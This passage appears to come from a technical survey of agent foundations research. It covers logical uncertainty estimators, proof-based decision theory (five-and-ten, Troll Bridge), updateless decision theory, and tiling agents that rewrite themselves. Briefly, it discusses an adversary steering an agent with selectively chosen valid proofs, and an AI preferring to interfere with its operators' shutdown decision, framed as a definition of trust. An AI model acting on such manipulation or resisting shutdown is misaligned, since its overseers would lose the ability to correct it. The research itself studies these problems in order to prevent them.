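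They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate, which fails, is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the arguments leave possible. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with no further information about either. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four must sum to 1. The midpoint estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. Presuming independence gives each 1/4, for the correct total of 1.

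One proposed test case is to estimate what fraction of all inputs make a logical circuit, built from "and", "or" and similar gates, output 1. We can treat the inputs to each gate as independent and work through the circuit from top to bottom. In an example with three inputs, this gives 30/64, but the correct answer is 1/4 because two of the gates share an input. A good estimator would correct its answer when someone pointed this out. Running the circuit on random inputs would also work here, but not when the fraction is tiny. Distinguishing a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials.

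Good arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone can therefore usually mislead the estimator by choosing which arguments to present, much as they could manipulate many agents that update on theorems by choosing which theorems to show them.

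A logical inductor would revise its credence in the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above only after many such arguments had led to good predictions. A heuristic estimator is supposed to update on the argument immediately. An inductor's methods might help to judge whether a proposed estimator is trustworthy. So far, the inductor has a definition, an algorithm and proofs, while the estimator is mostly a list of requirements.

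Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. They illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any digit is calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 returns it to 90. When all 20 digits are known, the sum is 78. Before seeing any digits, the estimator should expect its estimate after the first one to be 90 on average. This requirement resembles the inductor's trust in its later credences, but it would hold exactly and from the start.

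The requirement is hard to use as a test, because an estimator could satisfy it by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case and repeating its current answer. This motivated an external test, which requires the estimator's errors, averaged over a range of problems, to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For one natural problem, estimating the average product of several related bell-curve variables, finding a linear estimator that passes exactly is provably #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Under some assumptions about the predictors, an estimator can pass approximately with a reasonable amount of computation.

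### The best estimate a fast program can give

Computer scientists usually speak of approximation when an answer can be nearly right, such as a route slightly longer than the shortest one. A yes-or-no question has no nearly right answer, but Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, extended the idea to such questions by letting a program answer with a probability. For a reasoner with limited computing power, the unknown answer then has an expected value, much like the result of a coin toss. Alexander Appel later joined Kosoy in this work.

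The approach needs a family of problems and a rule for drawing them at random. We score a program by the average squared difference between its estimate and the correct answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A polynomial-time program is an optimal estimator if no other polynomial-time program scores better by more than a margin that shrinks to zero as the problems get larger.

Suppose half the answers in a family of yes-or-no problems are yes, and a quick check sorts the problems into two equal groups. In one group 90% of the answers are yes, and in the other 10% are. A program that always assigns yes a probability of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. One that assigns 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second has an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If no fast program can do better, 0.9 and 0.1 are the right credences for a fast reasoner, even though each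 problem has a fixed answer.

The errors of an optimal estimator are also uncorrelated with anything a fast program can calculate, apart from the vanishing margin. If they were correlated with some program's output, adding a small multiple of that output to the estimate would reduce the squared error. This property is close to the external test for heuristic estimators, but it uses every fast program as a predictor instead of a few simple ones. Kosoy proved that such estimators exist for some classes of problems and share many properties with ordinary probabilities.

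Unlike a logical inductor, an optimal estimator has a benchmark that takes computing time into account for each size of problem. But the benchmark depends on the family we choose, since a statement S can belong to many families and the best fast estimate for it may differ between them. If S is the only member of its family, the benchmark gives no guidance, because either the program "always answer 0" or the program "always answer 1" is perfect, and we do not know which.

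## How can an agent choose when it can reason about its own choice?

To choose an act, an agent needs more than good credences about mathematics. It also has to compare what would happen if it took each available act, although it will take only one. If the agent is a program that can read its own code, its choice is a mathematical fact that it may be able to prove in advance. Once it has proved that it will not take some act, it can prove any statement of the form "if I take this act, then X", however absurd X is.

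### Choosing by proof

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a simple agent that chooses by proof. A program called world runs a program called agent and outputs a payoff, and the agent can read the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the world outputs *u*". It then outputs the act with the highest payoff it has proved.

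His example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds 1,000. A second box holds 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Slepnev's version the predictor runs the agent's code, so it is always right. Short proofs show that taking both boxes yields 1,000 and that taking only the second yields 1,000,000, so the agent takes only the second.

The agent outputs only one act, so one of these two statements has a false premise, and a false premise implies anything, including an absurd payoff. Even so, if PA is consistent, the agent proves at most one payoff for each act. Suppose it proved two different payoffs for the same act. PA would then prove that the agent does not take this act, and therefore also that the act yields a billion. A long enough search would find that proof too, and the agent would take the act, which would make PA inconsistent. In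 a world as simple as Newcomb's problem, the payoff it proves is the one we would expect.

### The five-and-ten problem

A small change to the search rule removes this protection. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that can take and keep either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent looks for a proof of some statement "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It seems no such proof should exist.

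Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then succeeds, so it takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the 10, so the second half of P is also true, because its premise is false.

This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. An agent that searches long enough will find a proof and take the 5.

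The proof is correct, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call "if I take the 10, I get 0" a spurious counterfactual. More thinking does not help, since the agent makes this error only when it has enough time to find the proof. Experience does not help either, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees what it would get.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that accepts proofs from others, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that some act is best. A malicious helper can steer this agent to a bad act using only valid proofs. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for such agents.

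### Repairing the search

One repair is for the agent to look for short proofs first and act on the first payoffs it proves. In the five-and-ten problem, the real payoffs have very short proofs, so the agent takes the 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If we make the world program complicated enough without changing its payoffs, the proofs of the real payoffs become longer than the spurious proof, which hardly changes, and the agent finds the spurious proof first.

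Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when the search order makes an agent choose badly. His agent has an oracle that tells it whether PA proves any given statement, so it has no time limit. For each act, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the act would yield. If it checks 5 first for taking the 5, and 0 first for taking the 10, a proof by Löb's theorem again makes it take the 5. An order guarantees the best result, whatever the payoffs turn out to be, only if it starts with the highest possible payoff for every act. With such an order, if PA proved that the agent would not take some act, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for that act and take it despite the proof. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so no such proof exists.

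Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a rule with the same effect, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent looks for payoffs, it looks for a proof that it will not take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act immediately. A sound system therefore never proves that this agent won't take an act, and the agent never applies the rule. But the rule still prevents the agent from proving a payoff for an act by first proving that it won't take the act.

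The chicken rule prevents the agent from ever proving what it is about to do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to be sabotaging itself. He also notes that nobody has shown whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

Garrabrant suggested using proof length to decide which conditional statements describe real consequences. If "I do a, so I get 10" has a much shorter proof than "I do a, so I get 0", the agent should believe the first. Sam Eisenstat refuted the idea in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a version based on a kind of distance between statements, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

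### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's first counterexample is now better known in the form Demski gave it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. If the agent crosses and PA is consistent, it gets 10. If it crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. It can also wade through the stream and get 0. In the simplest version, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise takes the stream.

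Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then PA must have proved that crossing yields 10.
3. Crossing cannot yield both 10 and −10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also verify that it proved the payoff of 10, and that the agent crosses when this happens. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

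Steps 2 to 5 show that C follows from step 1. PA can prove this, so it proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. (Demski's proof applies Löb's theorem after assuming that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general, and assuming □C first avoids the problem.) The agent concludes that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it takes the stream. Yet if PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the troll never blows up the bridge.

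One reader used a shorter argument to defend the agent against the charge that it is making a mistake. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, so if the agent crosses, PA has proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Another reader observed that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

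Eisenstat replies that this reasoning runs backwards, from the agent's crossing to the proof search that caused it. An observer can legitimately reason this way, but a decision-maker wants to know what its act will cause. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, and a bad player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice must fail. In the discussion, Demski concedes that this reasoning can be sensible if the player has an independent reason to think the move is foolish. It is circular if the only reason is that a player who makes the move must be a fool.

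Demski accepts the decision not to cross for an agent that acts only on proof, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. He therefore gives a version in which the agent weighs risks and chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. The chicken rule still applies, so the agent takes any act to which it assigns probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if this rule makes the agent cross. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then crossing has a lower expected payoff than the stream, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, the agent can then prove, without the supposition, that crossing yields −10.

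This is much harder to defend. The argument still works if an explosion lowers the agent's utility by only 0.000001, so the agent gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a trivial risk. It never weighs the risk, because it has proved that the worst outcome would follow. Each step is valid for an agent designed this way, so the fault is in the design, which treats "PA proves that a implies u" as if it meant "doing a would bring about u". Dropping the chicken rule is no solution, because it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

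Another reader suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it found the proof. Demski answered that the proof is short and that an agent's first thoughts are usually unreliable. An agent that knew exactly when to stop would already have solved the harder problem of knowing which results of its own thinking to ignore.

### Acts with probability near zero

The usual way to use credences in a decision is to calculate the expected payoff of each act on the assumption that the agent takes it. For an act a and a payoff u, this requires

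P(u given a) = P(u and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it will not do a, the right-hand side is 0/0. If it is only nearly certain, the ratio is defined but may be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits and makes it go right. It expects terrible results from going right, because it would then be malfunctioning. This expectation could be its only reason for always going left, even if the path on the right is better.

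Rewarding the agent for accurate beliefs does not prevent this. A reader of Slepnev's post gave an example in which act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.99 to both "if I do act 1, I get 1" and "if I do act 2, I get 5". It then does act 2, and both statements are true.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that logical inductors can have the same problem. Consider an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses a logical inductor's prices to calculate its expected payoffs. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition fails, to push the expected payoff of taking the 10 below 5. The agent then takes the 5, so the bets are cancelled and the trader loses nothing. It can repeat this forever. The inductor still satisfies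 its definition, because other traders' bets on what happens if the agent takes the 10 are cancelled too, so they can't profit from correcting the price.

The first of Garrabrant's obstacles is that an agent cannot observe the results of acts it does not take. The standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an act at random or by some rule it cannot predict. This works in the repeated five-and-ten problem, where the agent sees what taking the 10 yields and learns to take it except when exploring. But an agent that explores must sometimes take every act, including disastrous ones.

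An agent can also learn the wrong policy from exploring. Suppose it receives the value of its note plus 100 times the probability a predictor assigns to it taking the 5. The predictor has the same information as the agent and cannot tell when the agent will explore. If the agent takes the 5 on 99% of days, it averages about 104. On the days it explores, it takes the 10 and gets 5 more, because the prediction is the same. So it learns to take the 10. The predictor learns to expect this, and the agent's average falls to about 11. The agent correctly learned what happens when it takes the 10 unexpectedly, which is different from what happens when it takes the 10 as a rule.

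Demski and Garrabrant give the more familiar example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The applicant might profit from a single theft that no one could predict, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character would not hire someone inclined to steal.

Exploration does not get an agent across Troll Bridge either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. A simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning, keeps crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

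### Holding hypotheses to their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question of what the options an agent did not choose would have yielded, by defining no reward for them. In each of a sequence of decisions, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

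- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises in these tests must fall without limit.

In the repeated five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the 5 yields a reward of 0.5 and taking the 10 yields 1. One hypothesis recommends the 10 and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct whenever the agent follows the recommendation, so tests can never discredit the hypothesis, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore settle at 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent must also earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the 10 in nearly every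 round. A belief that the 10 yields nothing can no longer persist by keeping the agent from taking the 10, because the agent has to test any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward.

The theory also handles bets on facts that are too hard to calculate. Suppose that in round t the agent can either take a certain 0.6 or receive the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ as its reward. If no rule available to the agent can predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 falls short by about 0.4 per test on average, so the agent may reject it. A hypothesis that recommends the certain 0.6 and promises 0.6 is always right, so the agent has to earn at least that much on average and learns to take the certain amount. If the certain amount were 0.4, hypotheses promising just under 0.5 for the digit would prove reliable, and the agent would learn to bet on the digits.

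An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids for control of the next decision, but it cannot bid more than it owns. The winner pays what it promised, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so a bankrupt one can always try again eventually. The total paid out per round shrinks to zero, so the effect of these trials on the agent's average does too.

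Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option is guaranteed to yield at least a certain amount, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, their boundedly rational agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take only the second box. In another problem, option A yields 1/2, and option B yields 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know what it was going to choose and would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The boundedly rational agent only finds that B yields 0 whenever it takes B, so it learns to choose A.

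Oesterheld and colleagues replace the maximisation of expected utility, and the logical omniscience it assumes, with a requirement about track records that a program can meet. They prove that, except in trivial cases, the program needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, though slightly more is enough. The agent considers only the reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. As with logical induction, all the guarantees hold only in the limit, so they do not help with a decision that the agent will face only once. Testing a hypothesis is also no safer than exploration if a single bad act would be fatal.

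### Choosing a policy before looking

So far, the agent has used everything it knows when choosing. The counterfactual mugging problem suggests that this can be a mistake. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

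Paying now costs 10 and brings nothing in return. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45, and refusing had an expected value of 0. An agent that expected the offer would have wanted to commit to paying.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes such a commitment unnecessary. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. A UDT agent finds the policy with the highest expected payoff according to the credences it had before observing anything. It then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation, so it pays in counterfactual mugging.

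The same issue arises whenever someone has a secret to keep. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his honest probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, for an expected loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents. An agent that decides after seeing a low card will show it, which gives away its high cards, while UDT keeps the low card hidden.

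A critic can reply that once the coin has landed heads, the agent can no longer get the 100, and that UDT chooses a policy when the agent asked which act to take. This objection has some force for an agent that meets the offer once and never expected it, but less for a designer, who has to choose the agent's program before knowing how any coin will land.

### When the coin is a digit of π

Suppose the predictor uses a remote digit of π instead of the coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for 10. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent 100, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each case a credence of 0.5, so paying looks worth 45, as with the coin. The agent then calculates the digit and finds it odd. Unlike tails in the coin case, an even digit was never possible, so the agent would be giving up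 10 for a benefit in a world that contradicts arithmetic.

The case for paying anyway is clearer if the predictor makes the offer for many digits, chosen without regard to their values, so that about half are even. An agent that always pays on odd digits loses 10 on about half the offers and receives 100 on the rest, for an average of about 45 per offer. An agent that refuses whenever it calculates that the digit is odd gets nothing. If an agent expects such offers and knows that it will refuse after calculating, it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand so that it pays. Work on tiling studies whether an agent can have a design that it never wants to rewrite.

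A logical inductor cannot simply follow UDT here, which is Garrabrant's second obstacle. In his example, an agent learns a bit that a much more powerful predictor does not yet know, then takes either the 5 or the 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The agent should therefore take the 10 when the bit is 1 and the 5 when it is 0. But an agent based on a logical inductor learns to take the 10 every time, because it cannot win the large reward when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it cannot change what it would have done had the bit been 0.

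A Bayesian agent could return to the credences it had before learning the bit and use them to choose a policy. An inductor doesn't form its prices by updating an earlier set of credences on new facts, so it has no prior to return to. It could use its own prices from an earlier day, but very early prices may be wildly wrong, since the theorems about inductors permit any behaviour at the start, and recent prices already incorporate the facts the agent is supposed to ignore.

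An agent also has reasons not to ignore what it has computed. It needs some mathematics to work out which policy is best, so someone has to decide which parts it keeps. The choice matters because a swindler could offer the π bet only on digits already known to be odd. An agent that disregarded its calculations and assumed the digits were chosen fairly would lose 10 every time. UDT also assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent smaller than its world has to be able to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self did not know enough to make decisions about them.

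One compromise is to ignore observations but accept the results of computations. Such an agent pays when the predictor tosses a coin and refuses when the predictor uses a digit that the agent has calculated. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it is less likely to commit before it understands the situation. However, it forgoes 45 per offer in the π game unless it manages to bind itself before it calculates. Deciding when to bind itself also takes thought, and the agent may learn the digit in the process. The line between the two kinds of fact is also not always clear, since an agent that reads the digit off a calculator's screen has both observed something and learned the result of a computation.

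Demski has since defended a position that allows both kinds of agent. He treats an agent as many separate decisions that share a purpose, and requires that these decisions not work against one another. How much the agent should ignore then depends on what it cares about. If it is sure that it values money equally whichever way the coin lands, refusing to pay loses an expected 45 by its own standards, so it should pay. If it cares only about the actual world, then when it learns how the coin landed, it also learns which world it cares about. Paying makes it 10 worse off if that is the heads world and 100 better off if it is the tails world, so neither policy is better in both worlds, and the agent may refuse. Demski acknowledges that he has not worked out the details. He also considers it a real drawback of UDT that someone has to supply the prior and decide which mathematical truths it should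 already contain.

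## Can an agent trust its future reasoning?

An agent relies on reasoning it has not yet done when it postpones a decision, rewrites its own code, or builds another agent to work for it. In each case, the present agent needs some reason to think that the later one, its successor, will choose well. An agent with such a reason can leave its successor's design unchanged, and researchers then say that the design tiles. Löb's theorem makes such reasons hard to find for an agent that acts only on proofs.

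### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates it with a simple agent. For every observation, this agent has a fallback act, such as doing nothing. A component that the designers do not fully trust may suggest another act, along with a proof in a formal system T that the act's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the suggested act if the proof is valid and the fallback if it is not. Anyone who believes that T is sound can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

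Suppose the component now suggests that the agent rewrite itself into a new agent of the same design. We would like T to prove that the rewrite is acceptable, as follows.

1. The new agent's fallback acts would do at least as well as the old fallback.
2. The new agent takes either its fallback act or an act that T proves to be at least as good.
3. If T proves that an act is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
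4. The new agent therefore does at least as well as its fallback, and so at least as well as the old one.

Line 1 is an assumption about the particular rewrite, and T can prove line 2 from the new agent's code. The argument fails at line 3, which is □φ → φ for every φ that compares an act with the fallback. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. To prove every instance of line 3, T would therefore have to prove that every possible act is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst choice available. So an agent that uses ZFC cannot justify the rewrite this way, even if the new program is obviously safe. People who trust ZFC find the argument convincing because they accept line 3 without a proof.

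The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 3 for a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is down to ZFC and can approve no more successors. Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays this, because counting down from any whole number eventually reaches zero. Each agent also proves less than the one before it, even though self-improvement was meant to produce better reasoners.

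Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is right about "for all" statements whose instances a program can check. If a program can simulate the world, "at no time does the agent destroy the world" is such a statement. An agent can then approve any number of rewrites, as long as it needs to trust its successors only about statements of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. The method does not cover claims that something will eventually happen, such as "someone will press the button".

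### Trust without prediction

An agent could avoid line 3 by working out in advance what its successor will do in every situation and proving each act good, but then it would hardly need the successor. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* recounts, they could still conclude from how it searched through possible games that it was trying to win and would do so effectively.

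When this kind of reasoning concerns an agent much like oneself, researchers call it Vingean reflection, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. A 2015 report from MIRI treats it as one part of keeping self-improving agents aligned with human interests. In a formal proof, the agent must refer to its successor's acts only in general terms, as in "every act the successor takes", without listing them. Lines 2 and 3 above meet this requirement. The difficulty is finding a substitute for line 3 that also meets it.

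### The procrastination paradox

Adding line 3 as an axiom would make T inconsistent. An example shows what an agent that trusted its successors this much might do. The agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

The agent reasons: "Suppose I wait. At the next step I will either press the button or have proved that it will get pressed anyway. Either way it gets pressed, so I may wait." The agent therefore waits, and because the same reasoning applies at every later step, it never presses the button.

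In the formal version, pressing is the fallback act, with a utility of 1, and waiting has whatever utility the agent achieves from the next step on. The agent can use line 3 to prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. This proof fails without line 3, so an agent that uses ZFC presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

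They also point out that the agent's reasoning needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and does not depend on the details of formal proof. Fallenstein showed that almost the same paradox arises in a system by Christiano and his co-authors that replaces proofs with probabilities.

### Assertible instead of true

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with an agent that, instead of rewriting itself, builds an assistant that proves theorems in the agent's own formal system. The agent may perform some act only if A is true, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent then knows that A is provable, but it cannot infer A from this. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the agent can never act.

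Letting the agent act on "A is provable" as well as on A does not cover every case. The agent might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, but be unable to prove that A(n) holds for all n.

Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The agent may infer "A is assertible" from A. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B, and if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. But the agent may not infer A from "A is assertible". It also may not assume that either a sentence or its negation holds if the sentence contains the new predicate. Adding either principle would bring back a version of the liar paradox.

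A system with these rules can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and that its consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because the system has no step from "assertible" to "true". Weaver then changes the condition for acting so that if the truth of A would permit an act, the assertibility of A also permits it. The agent can now act on its assistant's report, and also in the two harder cases.

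The designer still has to trust that the original axioms are true. Weaver proves that if they are, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough, because if the designer starts from PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It then proves that every other statement is assertible too, so the agent may do anything.

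A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve than an assistant that only reports theorems. Weaver first suggests forbidding the successor to act, or restricting which parts of its code an agent may rewrite. Alternatively, he would require less of earlier agents. The first agent would need to prove the goal statement with "it is assertible that" placed in front of it κ₁ times, and the next agent would need to prove it with κ₂ repetitions, where κ₂ is one less than κ₁. To allow an endless sequence of agents, Weaver adds infinitely many constants, each larger by one than the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but the extended system is consistent because every finite part of it is. All the agents can then use the same system. But the first agent has proved only that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over, where κ₁ is larger than any ordinary whole number, and it has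 no rule for inferring the goal itself from that. The condition also allows every agent to do nothing except activate the next.

### Not knowing what one knows

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, removes a different step from the proof of Löb's theorem. This step says that if something is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. The corresponding rule for knowledge is that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. Many standard logics of knowledge contain both this rule and the rule that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement, including contradictions.

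Ahrenbach's two logics drop the rule, which blocks Löb's derivation. Their agents do not always know whether they know something, but what they know is still true, and their beliefs never contradict one another. In the stronger logic, an agent may believe φ only if it does not also believe that it fails to know φ.

However, a shorter derivation leads to a contradiction without it. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

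1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D.
2. The agent therefore does not know D.
3. This is equivalent to D, so we have proved D.
4. In these logics the agent knows everything that is provable, so it knows D, which contradicts line 2.

This is the knower paradox, and it uses only principles that both logics keep. To show that Löb's theorem does not follow, Ahrenbach describes a situation in which it fails. That situation contains no self-referential sentences, though Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent must be able to form them. To avoid the paradox for such agents, the logics would also have to give up either the general rule that knowledge is true or the rule that the agent knows every theorem.

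### Proving that there will be proofs

In 2025 James Payor proposed that the agent prove that safety proofs will exist later, instead of proving that its successor is safe.

A simple version shows why this is easier. In it, an act is approved if it does no harm itself and the next act, if any, will come with a proof in T that it is also approved. (The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows.) The agent acts only when it has a proof that the act is approved, and otherwise shuts down harmlessly. To approve a successor with the same code, it only has to establish that the successor won't act without such a proof. It can read this from the code, as in line 2 of the original argument, and no longer needs line 3.

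An outsider who trusts T can go further and conclude that all of the agent's acts are harmless. The first act comes with a proof that it is approved, so it is harmless. The next act also comes with a proof, so it is harmless too, and so on forever. The agent itself knows that every later act will come with a proof of safety, but it cannot conclude from this that every later act will be safe.

This version also works only when the goal is to avoid something. If we adapted it to the button by calling an act approved when it presses the button or when the next act will come with a proof that it is approved, the agent could satisfy the condition by waiting forever.

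### Trust as expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility can trust its successor if it expects no gain from changing it, even without a proof that the successor will always be right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust this way, so that one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other's choices when given the chance. The definition also applies between people and machines. For example, an AI system trusts its operators in this sense if it would not prefer to interfere with their decision to shut it down.

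Their theorems concern two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses what the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its present observation. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. UDT 1.0 chooses a response only to the present observation, selecting the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's original credences. It treats its responses to other observations as uncertain.

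UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and knows which occasion it is. It gets 10 if it presses green both times, 5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.1 presses green both times. An agent using UDT 1.0 may press red if its original credences make it likely that it presses red on the other occasion.

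The theorem for UDT 1.1 has one assumption, policy fairness, which means that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour, even if one of them involves self-modification. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that leads to the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers the first. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could give less utility to agents that keep their design. But we can learn little about trust from the theorem, because the agent has already calculated all its later responses and leaves nothing for its successor to decide.

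The first theorem for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption called policy coordination. If a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must judge each response in it to be at least as good as its own response. This rules out cases like the red and green buttons. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to modify itself. Fairness implies that some policy without self-modification is just as good overall. Coordination then requires the agent to judge that policy's response to be at least as good as the modification, which contradicts its strict preference. The conclusion that the agent trusts itself therefore depends on coordination, which assumes that the agent thinks well of its own decisions. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

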